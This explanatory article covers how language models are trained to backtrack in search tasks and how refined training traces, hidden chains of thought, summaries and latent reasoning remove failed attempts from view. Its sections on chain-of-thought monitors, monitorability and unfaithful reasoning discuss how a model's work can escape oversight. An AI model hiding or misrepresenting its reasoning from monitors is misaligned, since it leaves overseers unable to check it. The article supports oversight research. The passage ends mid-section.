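# Hiding the search behind a model's displayed reasoning: training to backtrack and its cost in transparency

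## What is a search trace, and who could see it?

A search trace is text that records attempts to solve a problem, including failed attempts and each return to an earlier point to try something else. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write search traces when they work at length on a hard problem before answering. The companies that build these models often hide the traces from customers, and may also remove failed attempts from the training text. Both practices limit what people can find out about how a model reached an answer.

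### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings called weights. It continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, the network passes the text so far, including its own earlier output, through a stack of layers. The numbers these layers compute are the model's internal activations.

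The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models are trained in stages. Developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns general patterns, and then refine it for particular uses. One method of refinement is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example texts, so developers can teach it a way of working by supplying texts that demonstrate it. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. For example, a program might reward the correct answer to a sum without separately rewarding the reasoning that led to it. Developers can also train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

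A chain of thought is the full text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers. It is "raw" when nobody has edited or summarised it. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that sits high until it is ground and dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought immediately answers that the object is a sugar cube. A reasoning model, which developers have trained to write out its working, goes through the lines of the riddle, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean.

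The model uses this text to work out its answer as well as to explain it to a reader. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to earlier layers only through tokens that the model writes and then reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as working memory that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through. The paper adds that other relevant reasoning may never appear there.

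Backtracking means abandoning one approach and returning to an earlier point to try another. The term comes from computer science, where it refers to a family of algorithms that build a solution piece by piece and drop a partial solution once it cannot lead to a valid one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, reported that reinforcement learning had taught the model "to try a different approach when the current one isn't working".

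Researchers define backtracking differently. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) requires that the model abandon a path and explicitly return to an earlier step. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) includes any idea, calculation or approach that the model abandons or corrects in favour of a new one. A corrected multiplication error would count under the second definition but probably not the first, so different papers' figures for how often models backtrack may not be comparable.

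### A worked example

One small puzzle is to make 24 from 2, 5, 8 and 9, using each number once. The table shows an invented search trace for this puzzle beside a refined trajectory, which is a search trace that someone has edited before training to remove or shorten errors and detours.

| Search trace | Refined trajectory |
|---|---|
| 5 − 2 = 3, and 8 × 3 = 24. | |
| Check the numbers: 8, 5, 2. The 9 is missing, and the puzzle requires all four. | |
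| Go back to 2, 5, 8, 9. | |
| 9 − 5 = 4, and 8 − 2 = 6. | 9 − 5 = 4, and 8 − 2 = 6. |
| 4 × 6 = 24, and every number appears once. | 4 × 6 = 24, and every number appears once. |

Both columns end in the same correct solution, (9 − 5) × (8 − 2) = 24, and the right-hand one is quicker to check. But someone who reads only that column cannot know that the model first overlooked a constraint. Its first attempt, 8 × (5 − 2), also equals 24, so anyone who checked only the total would have accepted it.

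That reader also can't tell what made the model notice its mistake. In the left-hand column, the model goes back after counting the numbers. In another trace, it might have gone back only after a checking program rejected its answer, or started again without giving a reason. Cleaning up any of these traces would leave the same two lines. Even if an editor kept a remark that 8 × (5 − 2) leaves out the 9, the reader wouldn't see the count that exposed the mistake.

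In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) built about a million fine-tuning examples of this kind to train a very small model on a similar numbers game, where players don't have to use every number. A conventional search program produced the traces. In one trace, the target is 425 and the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The search multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, prints the word BACK, restores the original six numbers and then finds 10 × 50 − 75 = 425. The last line contains only that expression.

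This trace contains the return but no reason for it. The abandoned branch could still have succeeded, since 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) also equals 425. A reader can work this out only from the whole trace, because the last line doesn't show that a branch was abandoned.

### Four layers

A person who wants to know how a model reached its answer could look at the internal activations, the raw chain of thought, the displayed reasoning or the answer itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank almost the same four sources by their closeness to the model's computation, with a user-facing explanation last. They warn that each step away from the computation can lose information an overseer needs or add distortions.

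The activations are closest to the computation, but they are the hardest to use because they are long lists of numbers rather than text. Researchers study them with probes, which are small classifiers that detect a particular piece of information in the numbers. Nwadike and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a trace would end in a correct expression. By the end of the trace, the probes scored about 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers pushed the activations in the directions they had found, the model's reasoning did not consistently improve. A probe can therefore detect a sign that a trace will succeed without identifying what makes it succeed.

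The raw chain of thought for the puzzle would be the whole left-hand column. Displayed reasoning is whatever a product shows of it, which may be the raw text, a reasoning summary or nothing. A reasoning summary is a shorter account, often written by a second model. Here it might read "I looked for two factors of 24 and built them from the four numbers." The answer is the expression alone.

Even the raw text may not accurately reflect the computation that produced the answer. The extent to which it does is called faithfulness. In the puzzle, the count of the numbers appears in the trace before the decision to go back. If the count led to that decision, the text is faithful on that point. But the network might have detected the missing 9 several tokens earlier and then written the count as a plausible justification. The text would be the same in both cases, so only tests on the model itself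 could distinguish them.

### Four kinds of reader

Users are the people who type questions into a chat product. They get the answer and whatever reasoning the product displays.

Paying developers, who use a model through an application programming interface (API) in their own products or studies, are charged for its chain of thought whether or not they can read it. OpenAI bills its hidden reasoning tokens as output, from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response, and returns a summary only to developers who ask for one. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's models try approaches and abandon "paths that do not hold up", but no setting returns the raw text of this reasoning.

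Academic researchers who study a model through its API see no more than other paying developers do. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) studied how OpenAI models handled 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It assessed only the final output, because the raw reasoning was unavailable and the summaries were often empty, and possibly unfaithful when they were not.

Developers can also see reasoning that their users can't. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and developers who do can see the raw chain of thought. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI asks these developers to show users a summary instead, because the raw text might contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model.

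Outside evaluators test models on the public's behalf or under an agreement with the company. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a pilot risk assessment by METR, a non-profit evaluator, in which the participating companies shared raw chains of thought under agreed terms. The paper proposes extending such access to "qualified third parties", including governments, accredited researchers, evaluators who work inside the companies and independent verification organisations.

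The maker's own monitors can see the most. A monitor is a person or another model that reads a model's reasoning or actions to detect misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated version that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious cases. The company can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or review it more closely. OpenAI lists this kind of monitoring among its defences, alongside safety training and behavioural testing, and considers the reasoning text a useful signal during training and after release. A company can also study its model's activations, which it seldom shares with anyone else.

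A monitor that can read a model's entire chain of thought may still miss important problems. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and it depends on the monitor as well as on the text. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models grade other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The graders had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their verdicts on the analyses by one model, DeepSeek-14B, matched the human label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case, all three graders accepted an analysis whose central claim, about how a program measures a string of text, was wrong. Grading code analyses is not the same as catching deception, but the result shows that disclosing a model's reasoning is not enough to ensure oversight.

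### Three ways a failed attempt can drop out of sight

Suppose a user receives only the line (9 − 5) × (8 − 2) = 24. The model may have tried nothing else. If it did, the failed attempt could be missing because of how the developer prepared the training text, because of what the product displays, or because the model never wrote it down. The user sees the same line in every case, so these explanations are easy to confuse, but they have different downsides and affect different people.

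Before anyone uses the model, the developer cuts the failures from search traces and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the resulting refined trajectories. Any drawbacks come from what the model learns to do and write, and they affect every later reader, including the company's own monitors, which can read only the text the model produces. Experiments have to test whether the trained model will make mistakes or backtrack, because the editing alone does not determine this.

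When a company withholds failed attempts from the display, the model has already written them. The attempt at 8 × (5 − 2) is in the raw chain of thought, which the company can read but the customer cannot. Li and colleagues note that a provider's summary may drop backtracking, hedging and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. This makes the reasoning less transparent to anyone without access to the raw trace, and the company could reverse that by changing what it shows. What the company shows also doesn't depend on the training text. It can train on unedited traces and hide the resulting reasoning, or train on refined traces and publish everything the model writes.

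If a model never writes down its search, there is no text to disclose. Some researchers design models to do latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal activations without being put into words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counted a case as backtracking if one answer to a question led for at least three consecutive internal steps, and another then led for at least three and became the final choice. The basic version of the model met that test in 32% of cases. Davies and Bearman report that no leading commercial model is confirmed to use an architecture built for latent reasoning. Ordinary models can still do some unwritten work. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites earlier findings that extra tokens can help a model compute even without training for hidden reasoning.

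Unwritten search would also be hidden from the maker, whose monitors would have to rely on the model's activations or actions. In the puzzle, the network would have favoured 8 × (5 − 2) at first, dropped it, and written only the two lines in the right-hand column. Even its complete, unedited chain of thought would then match the refined trajectory word for word.

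## How are language models trained to backtrack?

Developers can teach a model to backtrack by training it on examples of searches that reach dead ends and recover. They can also reward correct answers, which reinforces backtracking when it leads to them. Researchers have tested both approaches largely on Countdown, a game in which players combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A simple program can search for Countdown solutions and check any answer, so researchers can generate hundreds of thousands of training examples with little effort.

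### Writing a search out as text

Most training text shows finished work without the mistakes that came before it. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues argued in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) that this leaves language models unable to recover from errors. To test the idea, they wrote 12 search strategies for Countdown with four starting numbers. Some searched depth-first, following one branch to its end before trying another. Others searched breadth-first, comparing several branches at each step. Each strategy chose which branches to pursue using a rule of thumb, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target.

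The researchers then turned each search into a string of text. *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) includes an example in this format, with a target of 25 and the numbers 56, 58, 15 and 8. The program subtracts 56 from 58, which leaves 15, 8 and 2. It multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 15, which gives 31. The trace records that 31 does not equal 25, which earlier position the program returns to, and which numbers are available there. Three more attempts end in 1, 22 and 38. The program then adds 15 and 8 to get 23, and adds the remaining 2 to reach 25.

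Such a trace includes every dead end and every return. But Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out the program's rules of thumb for choosing branches, because they expected a model to form its own and improve them with training. A reader can therefore see where the program went back to, but not why it preferred one branch to another.

Two models, each with 250 million weights, were trained from scratch on the same 500,000 problems. One learned from search traces, only 57% of which reached the target, so it saw about 285,000 correct solutions. The other learned from 500,000 optimal paths, which contain only the steps of a correct solution. Despite seeing fewer correct solutions, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems with new sets of numbers, while the model trained on optimal paths solved 25.73%.

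This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of backtracking, because some of the difference may come from extra computation. The model trained on searches could use up to 4,096 tokens for its attempts and scored a point if any was correct, while the other model had one short attempt.

In a second stage, the model learned from its own searches. In one method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the model attempted many problems, a program kept the traces that reached the target, and the model trained on those. Three rounds added about 5 percentage points. A form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short traces added about 6.

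The improved models also solved about 36% of a set of problems that the search programs had failed to solve when the researchers built the training data. That figure overstates how far the models surpassed the search programs, because another of the 12 search strategies might have solved many of those problems. The models solved about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

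### Inserting the right step into a failed search

Optimal paths still contain useful information, and Moon and colleagues looked for a way to use it without giving up the search. They first took a model trained on search traces, gave it the first one or two steps of a correct three-step solution, and let it continue. It reached the target 73% of the time with one step and 92% with two. However, the model assigned these traces a low probability, meaning they were unlike its usual output, and the researchers worried that training on them would damage its ability to search.

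They solved this by inserting correct steps into the model's own failed searches. Suppose the model is working on the earlier puzzle, making 24 from 2, 5, 8 and 9, and tries 8 × 5, then 9 × 5, then 9 − 8. None of these can lead to 24. A program that has a correct solution picks one of the attempts at random, say 9 − 8, and replaces it with the correct step, 9 − 5. It deletes everything after that, and the model continues. If the model fails again, the program inserts the next correct step in the same way. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the traces that succeed.

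After further reinforcement learning, the model trained on guided traces solved 74.8% of problems with targets that had appeared in training and 73.3% of those with new targets. A model trained without the guided traces solved 65.1% and 65.9% after the same reinforcement learning. Moon and colleagues also gave this second model an extra reward for reaching the correct intermediate steps, but that raised its scores by less than one point, much less than the guided traces did.

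The editing also makes the training text a misleading record of the model's search. In the example, the program supplied the step 9 − 5, but a reader would see two failed attempts followed by a third that works, as if the model had found that step by persisting. This is almost the reverse of a refined trajectory, since the program keeps the failed attempts and adds the successful one.

### Training a model to decide when to go back

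Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, trained models to recognise a bad step instead of reproducing a whole search. Half of their 500,000 training examples were correct Countdown solutions. Each of the others contained the start of a correct solution, one wrong step and a special marker that means "go back". In one example, the target is 62 and the numbers are 2, 39, 45 and 10. The first step is 45 − 39 = 6. The wrong step is 39 + 6 = 45, which uses the 39 again, and the marker comes immediately after it.

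Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to write the wrong step as well as the marker, because it trains the model to predict every token. Yang and colleagues therefore left the wrong step out of the calculation. For a problem x, a correct opening p and a wrong step e, training on a backtracking example minimises

−log P(p | x) − log P(marker | x, p, e).

The first term is small when the model is likely to write the correct opening, and the second is small when the model is likely to write the marker after the mistake. No term trains the model to write e, although the model still reads it.

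When the trained model works on a new problem, a separate program does the backtracking. The model first samples N continuations. The program keeps those without a backtrack marker as candidates. For some of those with a marker, it deletes the last step and has the model try again. It can repeat this process up to b times. It then returns the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability. The deleted steps don't appear in that candidate, so the user cannot tell that the model backtracked.

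The paper reports a gain of more than 40 percentage points over training on optimal paths alone, but the two scores come from very different amounts of computation. The table gives results for a model with one billion weights, on targets it had seen in training.

| Training examples | How the model produced its answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | One attempt | 28.60% |
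| Correct solutions and backtracking examples | One attempt | 28.92% |
| Correct solutions and backtracking examples | N = 32, no returns | 70.66% |
| Correct solutions and backtracking examples | N = 32, one round of returns | 73.54% |

The gain of about 45 points is the difference between the first and last rows. Training on the backtracking examples made almost no difference when the model had one attempt, and backtracking itself added only about 3 points. Most of the improvement came from sampling many continuations and discarding those the model had marked as bad. The marker seems to be a useful filter. When the researchers instead used a separate scoring model to choose among eight complete answers, accuracy reached only 41%, and fell as they sampled more answers.

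Yang and colleagues found that a model trained only on optimal paths solved 50.8% of mazes measuring 30 by 30 squares. Adding backtracking examples to the training raised this to 83.0% with a single attempt. Learning to recognise mistakes can therefore help even when no program acts on the marker, although it didn't in Countdown.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions this process found. After three rounds, the Countdown model solved 79.63% of problems in one attempt, writing 34 tokens on average. The researchers list the earlier Stream of Search model at 55.45% and 3,160 tokens. The new model's training data came from a search, but its output contains little more than a solution.

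Models can use similar markers to retract unsafe text. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) inserts harmful passages into safe responses and trains a model to output a command that gives the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove. The model then continues with safe text.

### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning can produce backtracking without worked examples of it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) bases its outcome reward on the final token alone. Under an outcome reward, two traces that end in the same answer earn the same reward, even if one contains a careful search and the other contains nonsense.

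In a typical training step, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the unsuccessful ones less likely. If the attempts in which the model writes "wait" and tries another method succeed more often than the rest, it will write "wait" more often, without anyone having to label backtracking as a good move.

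The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company took a model that had learned only from general text and trained it to write its reasoning before its answer. This model, R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Its reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format, but not on the quality of the reasoning. Because of the format check, this was not a pure outcome reward.

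During training, R1-Zero's responses grew longer and more accurate. DeepSeek also observed a sudden rise in the word "wait" when the model reconsidered its work, and called this an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders. To produce the finished model, R1, DeepSeek used further training, partly to make the reasoning easier to read.

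OpenAI likewise credits reinforcement learning for o1's backtracking, and reports that the model's accuracy rose both with more training and with more time to think. But its announcement doesn't describe the reward or the training data, so we can't tell from it whether o1 learned to backtrack without demonstrations. DeepSeek's account is better evidence on that point.

An outcome reward can strengthen backtracking only if the model already does it occasionally. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared two models with about three billion weights each on Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already tended to check its work and go back, improved far more from reinforcement learning than Llama-3.2-3B, which lacked these habits. When the researchers gave Llama training text that contained the habits, it improved about as much as Qwen. This is good evidence that the habits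 caused the difference, at least on Countdown. It also suggests that a model trained to backtrack "without demonstrations" may still have picked up some backtracking from its general training text, so the phrase should mean only that no demonstrations were chosen for the purpose.

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its starting models could not backtrack usefully, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on constructed examples. The models learned examples that returned to a promising earlier step more easily than examples that joined an arbitrary wrong solution to a correct one.

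The best number of backtracks per training example depends on the task. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) found that one worked best for Countdown. For Sudoku, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 28.9% after training on examples with five backtracks, compared with 14.4% after training on examples with none. For one-dimensional pattern puzzles, the easiest task, training on backtracking examples generally lowered performance.

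### One long search or many short attempts

A model that backtracks uses its computation to write one long text. It could instead use the same computation to write many short solutions, from which a program picks one that works. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared these strategies on Countdown and Sudoku, and corrected for the extra computation that complicates the earlier Countdown results.

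Researchers trained small models from scratch. For each game, a backtracking model learned from depth-first search traces, including the failures, while a direct model learned from only the correct paths in those traces. In Countdown, the direct model trained only on the 285,000 problems that the search had solved, so it didn't see more correct solutions than the backtracking model.

The researchers then gave both models the same budget of arithmetic operations. They estimated the total as

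N × L × (c × T + d × T(T + 1)/2),

where N is the number of texts, L the number of layers in the network, T the number of tokens in each text, c the fixed cost of a token in each layer, and d the width of the network. The last term grows roughly with the square of the length, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones. Eight solutions of 512 tokens contain as many tokens as one trace of 4,096, but their total for this last term is only about an eighth as large. Counting tokens alone would therefore have favoured backtracking.

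The backtracking model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model wrote as many separate solutions as the budget allowed, and succeeded if any was correct. On 200 unseen problems, the direct model did better at Countdown at every budget, while the backtracking model did better at Sudoku.

Part of the explanation is that the backtracking model copied the weaknesses of the depth-first program that produced its training traces. The program solved only 57% of the Countdown problems, and making the model larger didn't help it go beyond those traces. The direct model could find better strategies, and it often solved problems in far fewer attempts than the program needed. In Sudoku, the program solved about 98% of the boards, so copying it limited the model much less.

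The games also differ in how many decisions a solution requires. Countdown with four numbers takes three steps, while the Sudoku boards had 50 to 60 empty squares. To test whether this explains the different results, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown problems together, which narrowed the direct model's lead and sometimes reversed it. They also filled in about ten more squares on each Sudoku board. This reduced the backtracking model's lead for the larger of two model sizes, but the results for the smaller one were unclear. The number of steps probably matters, but it may not fully explain why the results differ between the games.

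The direct model's success also depended on a perfect checker. When the researchers instead chose whichever Countdown solution the model wrote most often, the model did little better than with a single attempt. The result therefore applies best to problems where a program can check whether an answer is correct, such as code with good tests, and less well to legal arguments, where nobody can easily check 50 drafts.

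After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown test problems, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from. Its score was now roughly level with the direct model's before reinforcement learning, and its searches had become less like the program's. Reinforcement learning also made the direct model much better on its first attempt, at about 42%, but its solutions became less varied, so extra attempts helped less than before.

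These findings bear on a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. Yang and colleagues cite studies suggesting that it cannot take a model's backtracking beyond what the starting model could do. The direct model's results fit that view, since the problems it learned to solve on its first attempt were ones it could already solve within 64 attempts. The backtracking model's results are harder to explain that way because its search strategy changed. But Qin and colleagues used models with 17 million weights for the main Countdown comparison, so neither result settles the question for large commercial models.

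Shortening the backtracking model's training traces improved its performance, which suggests that the model didn't need to write out every step.

### When a model copies the wording of a search

A language model can learn poorly from the steps of a search program even when the program works well. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, studied nine kinds of puzzle from a public competition. Patel wrote a program to solve each kind, turned the program's steps into text and fine-tuned a language model with 30 billion weights on that text. The model learned to solve four kinds almost perfectly, including writing Roman numerals and converting units.

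The model rarely solved cryptarithms, in which symbols stand for digits and each puzzle uses a new code. The arithmetic operations are also hidden, and the numbers may be written backwards. A solver has to find a code that makes all the example equations true at once. Patel's search program solved about 71% of the puzzles where the examples included the operation needed for the answer. The model solved between 1% and 7% of them, across 11 ways of writing out the reasoning. Reinforcement learning didn't raise its accuracy, because the model almost never found a correct answer to reward.

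Patel checked 7,566 lines from the model's traces for errors. The arithmetic was nearly always right, but the conclusions often didn't follow from it. In one line, the model looked for a multiplication ending in 4 and correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4. It then concluded that nothing matched and dropped the correct operation. In the most common type of line that ruled something out, the arithmetic was always right, but the conclusion was right only 34.9% of the time.

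In the training text, the words "none matches" always followed calculations in which nothing matched. The model learned where those words usually appear but did not learn to make them depend on the calculation, a problem Patel calls "verdict-as-token". Standard measures of training progress did not reveal it, because they tested the model on correct text that someone else had written. The problem appeared only when the model had to continue from its own output.

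A model can therefore write convincing steps of a search without carrying them out. But Patel could detect this failure only because the model's output included both the calculations and the conclusions, and a summary stating that the model had ruled out an operation would have hidden it.

Patel attributes the failure to the lack of a step-by-step derivation for the model to imitate. The program finds the code by guessing, keeping track of what remains possible and undoing guesses that fail. A version limited to deductions solved only 1 of 659 puzzles. To test the explanation, Patel gave the model different amounts of the code. Accuracy was 3% with none of it, 4.8% with half and 57.1% with all of it. This supports Patel's explanation, since half the code removed only part of the guessing and barely helped. But the test used just 42 puzzles, and supplying the full code also makes the task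 easier in general.

The title of Patel's paper is broader than its evidence. Gandhi and colleagues used imitation to teach a model to search in Countdown, with moderate success. Countdown may be easier to imitate because each position in the trace lists the remaining numbers and each check compares two numbers on the same line. A cryptarithm solver, by contrast, has to track possibilities across several equations. Patel also ran each training experiment only once, limited traces to 7,680 tokens and didn't fine-tune any of the largest models. Longer traces or stronger models might give better results.

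Another of the nine tasks shows that a model can sometimes learn from its own search. The task was to work out a hidden rule that changes a string of eight binary digits. With Patel's handwritten explanations, accuracy was only 5% to 6%, because they stated the rule without showing how to find it. Patel then trained the model on its own successful attempts, as in STaR, and accuracy rose from 52.6% to 67.8% over two rounds.

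The team that won the competition handled cryptarithms by taking most of the search out of the model's reasoning. Before training, a program worked out the possible solutions for 4,205 patterns of symbols, and the team then trained the model to memorise them. On a new puzzle, the model recalls a short list of candidates and checks them against the other equations. Its trace shows the candidates and the checks, but not the program's search that produced the list.

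## What changes when the mistakes are cut out of the training text?

Cutting failed attempts out of the training text removes the record of a search, but the trained model may still search. In one experiment with small models, the failures reappeared as separate answers that a program had to sort through. In another, the model either made fewer mistakes or did part of the search in its internal activations, and the published results don't show which. There is less evidence about large commercial models because outsiders can rarely examine their training text.

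### How developers edit a search trace

The simplest edit keeps only the successful path. Qin and colleagues trained a direct model on text edited this way and compared it with a backtracking model. In one of their Countdown examples, the target is 16 and the numbers are 96, 11, 78 and 22. The search program starts with 96 − 78 = 18, then reaches four dead ends, at 7, 29, 15 and 29 again, before finding 22 ÷ 11 = 2 and 18 − 2 = 16. The edited version keeps only the three calculations that lead to 16.

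In Sudoku, the same edit can also make a guess look like a deduction. The search program fills in a digit when the rules leave only one possibility. Otherwise it guesses, and the trace labels the guess and lists the alternatives. In one example, a square could be 3 or 9. The program guesses 3, reaches two dead ends, and returns to try 9. The refined trajectory gives the 9 in the same format as the deduced digits, so a reader could easily assume that it followed from the rules.

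The direct model's training text contained no failed attempts, but many of the separate solutions it wrote for each problem still failed. The search had moved from the text to repeated sampling, so someone who receives only the winning solution won't see it.

Developers can also drop selected steps and keep the rest of the search, including the failures. Qin and colleagues tried this too, but the results are harder to interpret. Developers who want readable reasoning can have people or another model rewrite the traces, as DeepSeek did for R1.

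Another option is to take a model that already writes long searches and reward it for short, correct traces, as Gandhi and colleagues did. No one has to edit the traces, because the training itself makes long searches less likely. But the model gets the same reward whether it has stopped making mistakes or has only stopped writing them down.

### DeepSeek's readable reasoning

DeepSeek rewrote traces mainly to improve its product. R1-Zero, which it had trained without worked examples, produced reasoning that mixed English and Chinese and was often hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company turned R1-Zero's output into starting examples for R1.

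R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of problems. DeepSeek kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, and used automatic rules to reject traces with repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style. A language model then used their rewrites as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results.

This process left backtracking in the training text. DeepSeek preferred traces that included reflection and verification, and its published examples contain "wait" and repeated checks. But it discarded every trace that ended in a wrong answer, so the only mistakes left in R1's starting examples were ones the model had recovered from.

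The rewriting also changed the voice. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek explains that users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but acknowledges that it may produce "unwarranted trust". It attributes the vivid style mostly to its own engineering rather than to humanlike intelligence. A reader who takes "Hmm, let me check that" as a sign of real doubt may be responding to a style DeepSeek chose.

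R1-Zero finished with only an answer, so DeepSeek added a closing summary to the examples. It gave the reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, and asked for a clean, concise solution that showed the key steps. DeepSeek told the model not to add reasoning that wasn't in the original, but didn't ask it to mention failed attempts.

One published training example shows what a closing summary can leave out. The problem is to find a whole number n for which √(n⁴ + 289) is also a whole number, though the model has to derive this expression first. The model starts with a geometric picture, runs into a difficulty and switches to calculus. It then writes that the result "seems too simplified" and rechecks its steps. Next it looks for two factors whose product is 289, finds that 17 × 17 would make n zero, and uses 1 × 289 to get n = 12.

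The summary presents the geometry and the calculus as consecutive parts of one plan. It omits the model's doubt and second look, and calls 1 × 289 the valid pair without explaining why 17 × 17 fails. The answer is correct, and a mathematician could easily fill the gap, but the summary is misleading about how the model reached the answer.

DeepSeek later collected about 600,000 more reasoning examples from a partly trained R1. It again kept only correct answers, and it filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For sums as easy as 1 + 1, it supplied short examples to keep the reasoning brief. For some tasks outside mathematics and coding, it had DeepSeek-V3 write a plausible chain of thought to go before the answer, so R1 learned partly from reasoning that another model had written in a prescribed style.

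To make the reasoning more readable, DeepSeek added a reward during reinforcement learning equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a test on a seven-billion-weight model, this kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek also conceded that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential that human habits of thought would limit. The language test covered only the choice of language, so we can't tell from it whether the rewriting changed how R1 searches.

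### Did the search move inside the model?

Qin and colleagues suspected that their backtracking model wrote more than it needed to. They guessed that a model could plan one step ahead in Countdown without writing that step down. To test this, they removed the last search step from the training traces and trained a new model, which they call the think-backtrack model, on the shorter text.

In the puzzle with a target of 16, the full trace reaches the numbers 18 and 11, includes the calculations 18 − 11 = 7 and 18 + 11 = 29, and then backtracks. A model that skips this step has to judge from 18 and 11 alone whether they can make 16.

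With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the full-trace model solved 102 of 200 test problems and the think-backtrack model solved 124. The think-backtrack model also did about as well as the direct model with many attempts, which the full-trace model had failed to do. Qin and colleagues conclude that the think-backtrack model had internalised part of its reasoning, and that having to write out every step had made the full-trace model less likely to do so.

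This interpretation is partly right. If a model skips a calculation and still gets the correct answer, its network has probably done some equivalent work. But two numbers can be combined in only a few ways, and a network could plausibly consider them all at once, looking one step ahead without backtracking. Even if the interpretation is correct, the experiment shows only that the last step of the search moved inside the model, while the backtracking at earlier steps stayed in the text.

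A simpler explanation is that the think-backtrack model made fewer errors, perhaps because it learned to avoid unpromising pairs of numbers and so had less to search. The paper sometimes describes the result this way, attributing it to shorter traces that taught the model to avoid mistakes. If so, the model's shorter trace is a fair record of a shorter search, but if the model tried the calculations internally, the trace leaves some attempts out.

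Shorter steps also let the model fit more of its search into the 4,096-token limit, which alone may explain why it solved more problems.

Both models solved 83 of the problems, only the think-backtrack model solved another 41, and only the full-trace model solved another 19. If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as 41 to 19 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. However, the main text states that the think-backtrack model solved a superset of the problems the full-trace model solved, when in fact it missed 19 of them. A model that ran the same search with one silent step, and had more room to write, should have solved nearly all of the full-trace model's 102 problems. Missing 19 suggests that the think-backtrack model either searched differently or often got the silent step wrong.

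Other tests could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the full-trace model a higher token limit. They could also count the dead ends that the think-backtrack model enters, as Qin and colleagues did for their other models, or look in the activations for the results of calculations the model never wrote down. Qin and colleagues studied only the model's output, so they can't tell an internal search from a better first guess.

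### Solving mazes with the wrong search trace

If a model can benefit from a step that it leaves out of its text, the text might also describe something quite different from the work that produces the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this in *Beyond Semantics* by training models on search traces from other problems.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The traces came from A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard program for finding shortest paths. A* gives each cell n a score,

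f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go. In these mazes, h(n) is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance. The program always continues from the cell with the lowest score, so it may drop one route for another and come back later. The trace has a "create" line for each cell the program discovers and a "close" line for each cell it continues from. It therefore includes cells that turn out not to be on the path.

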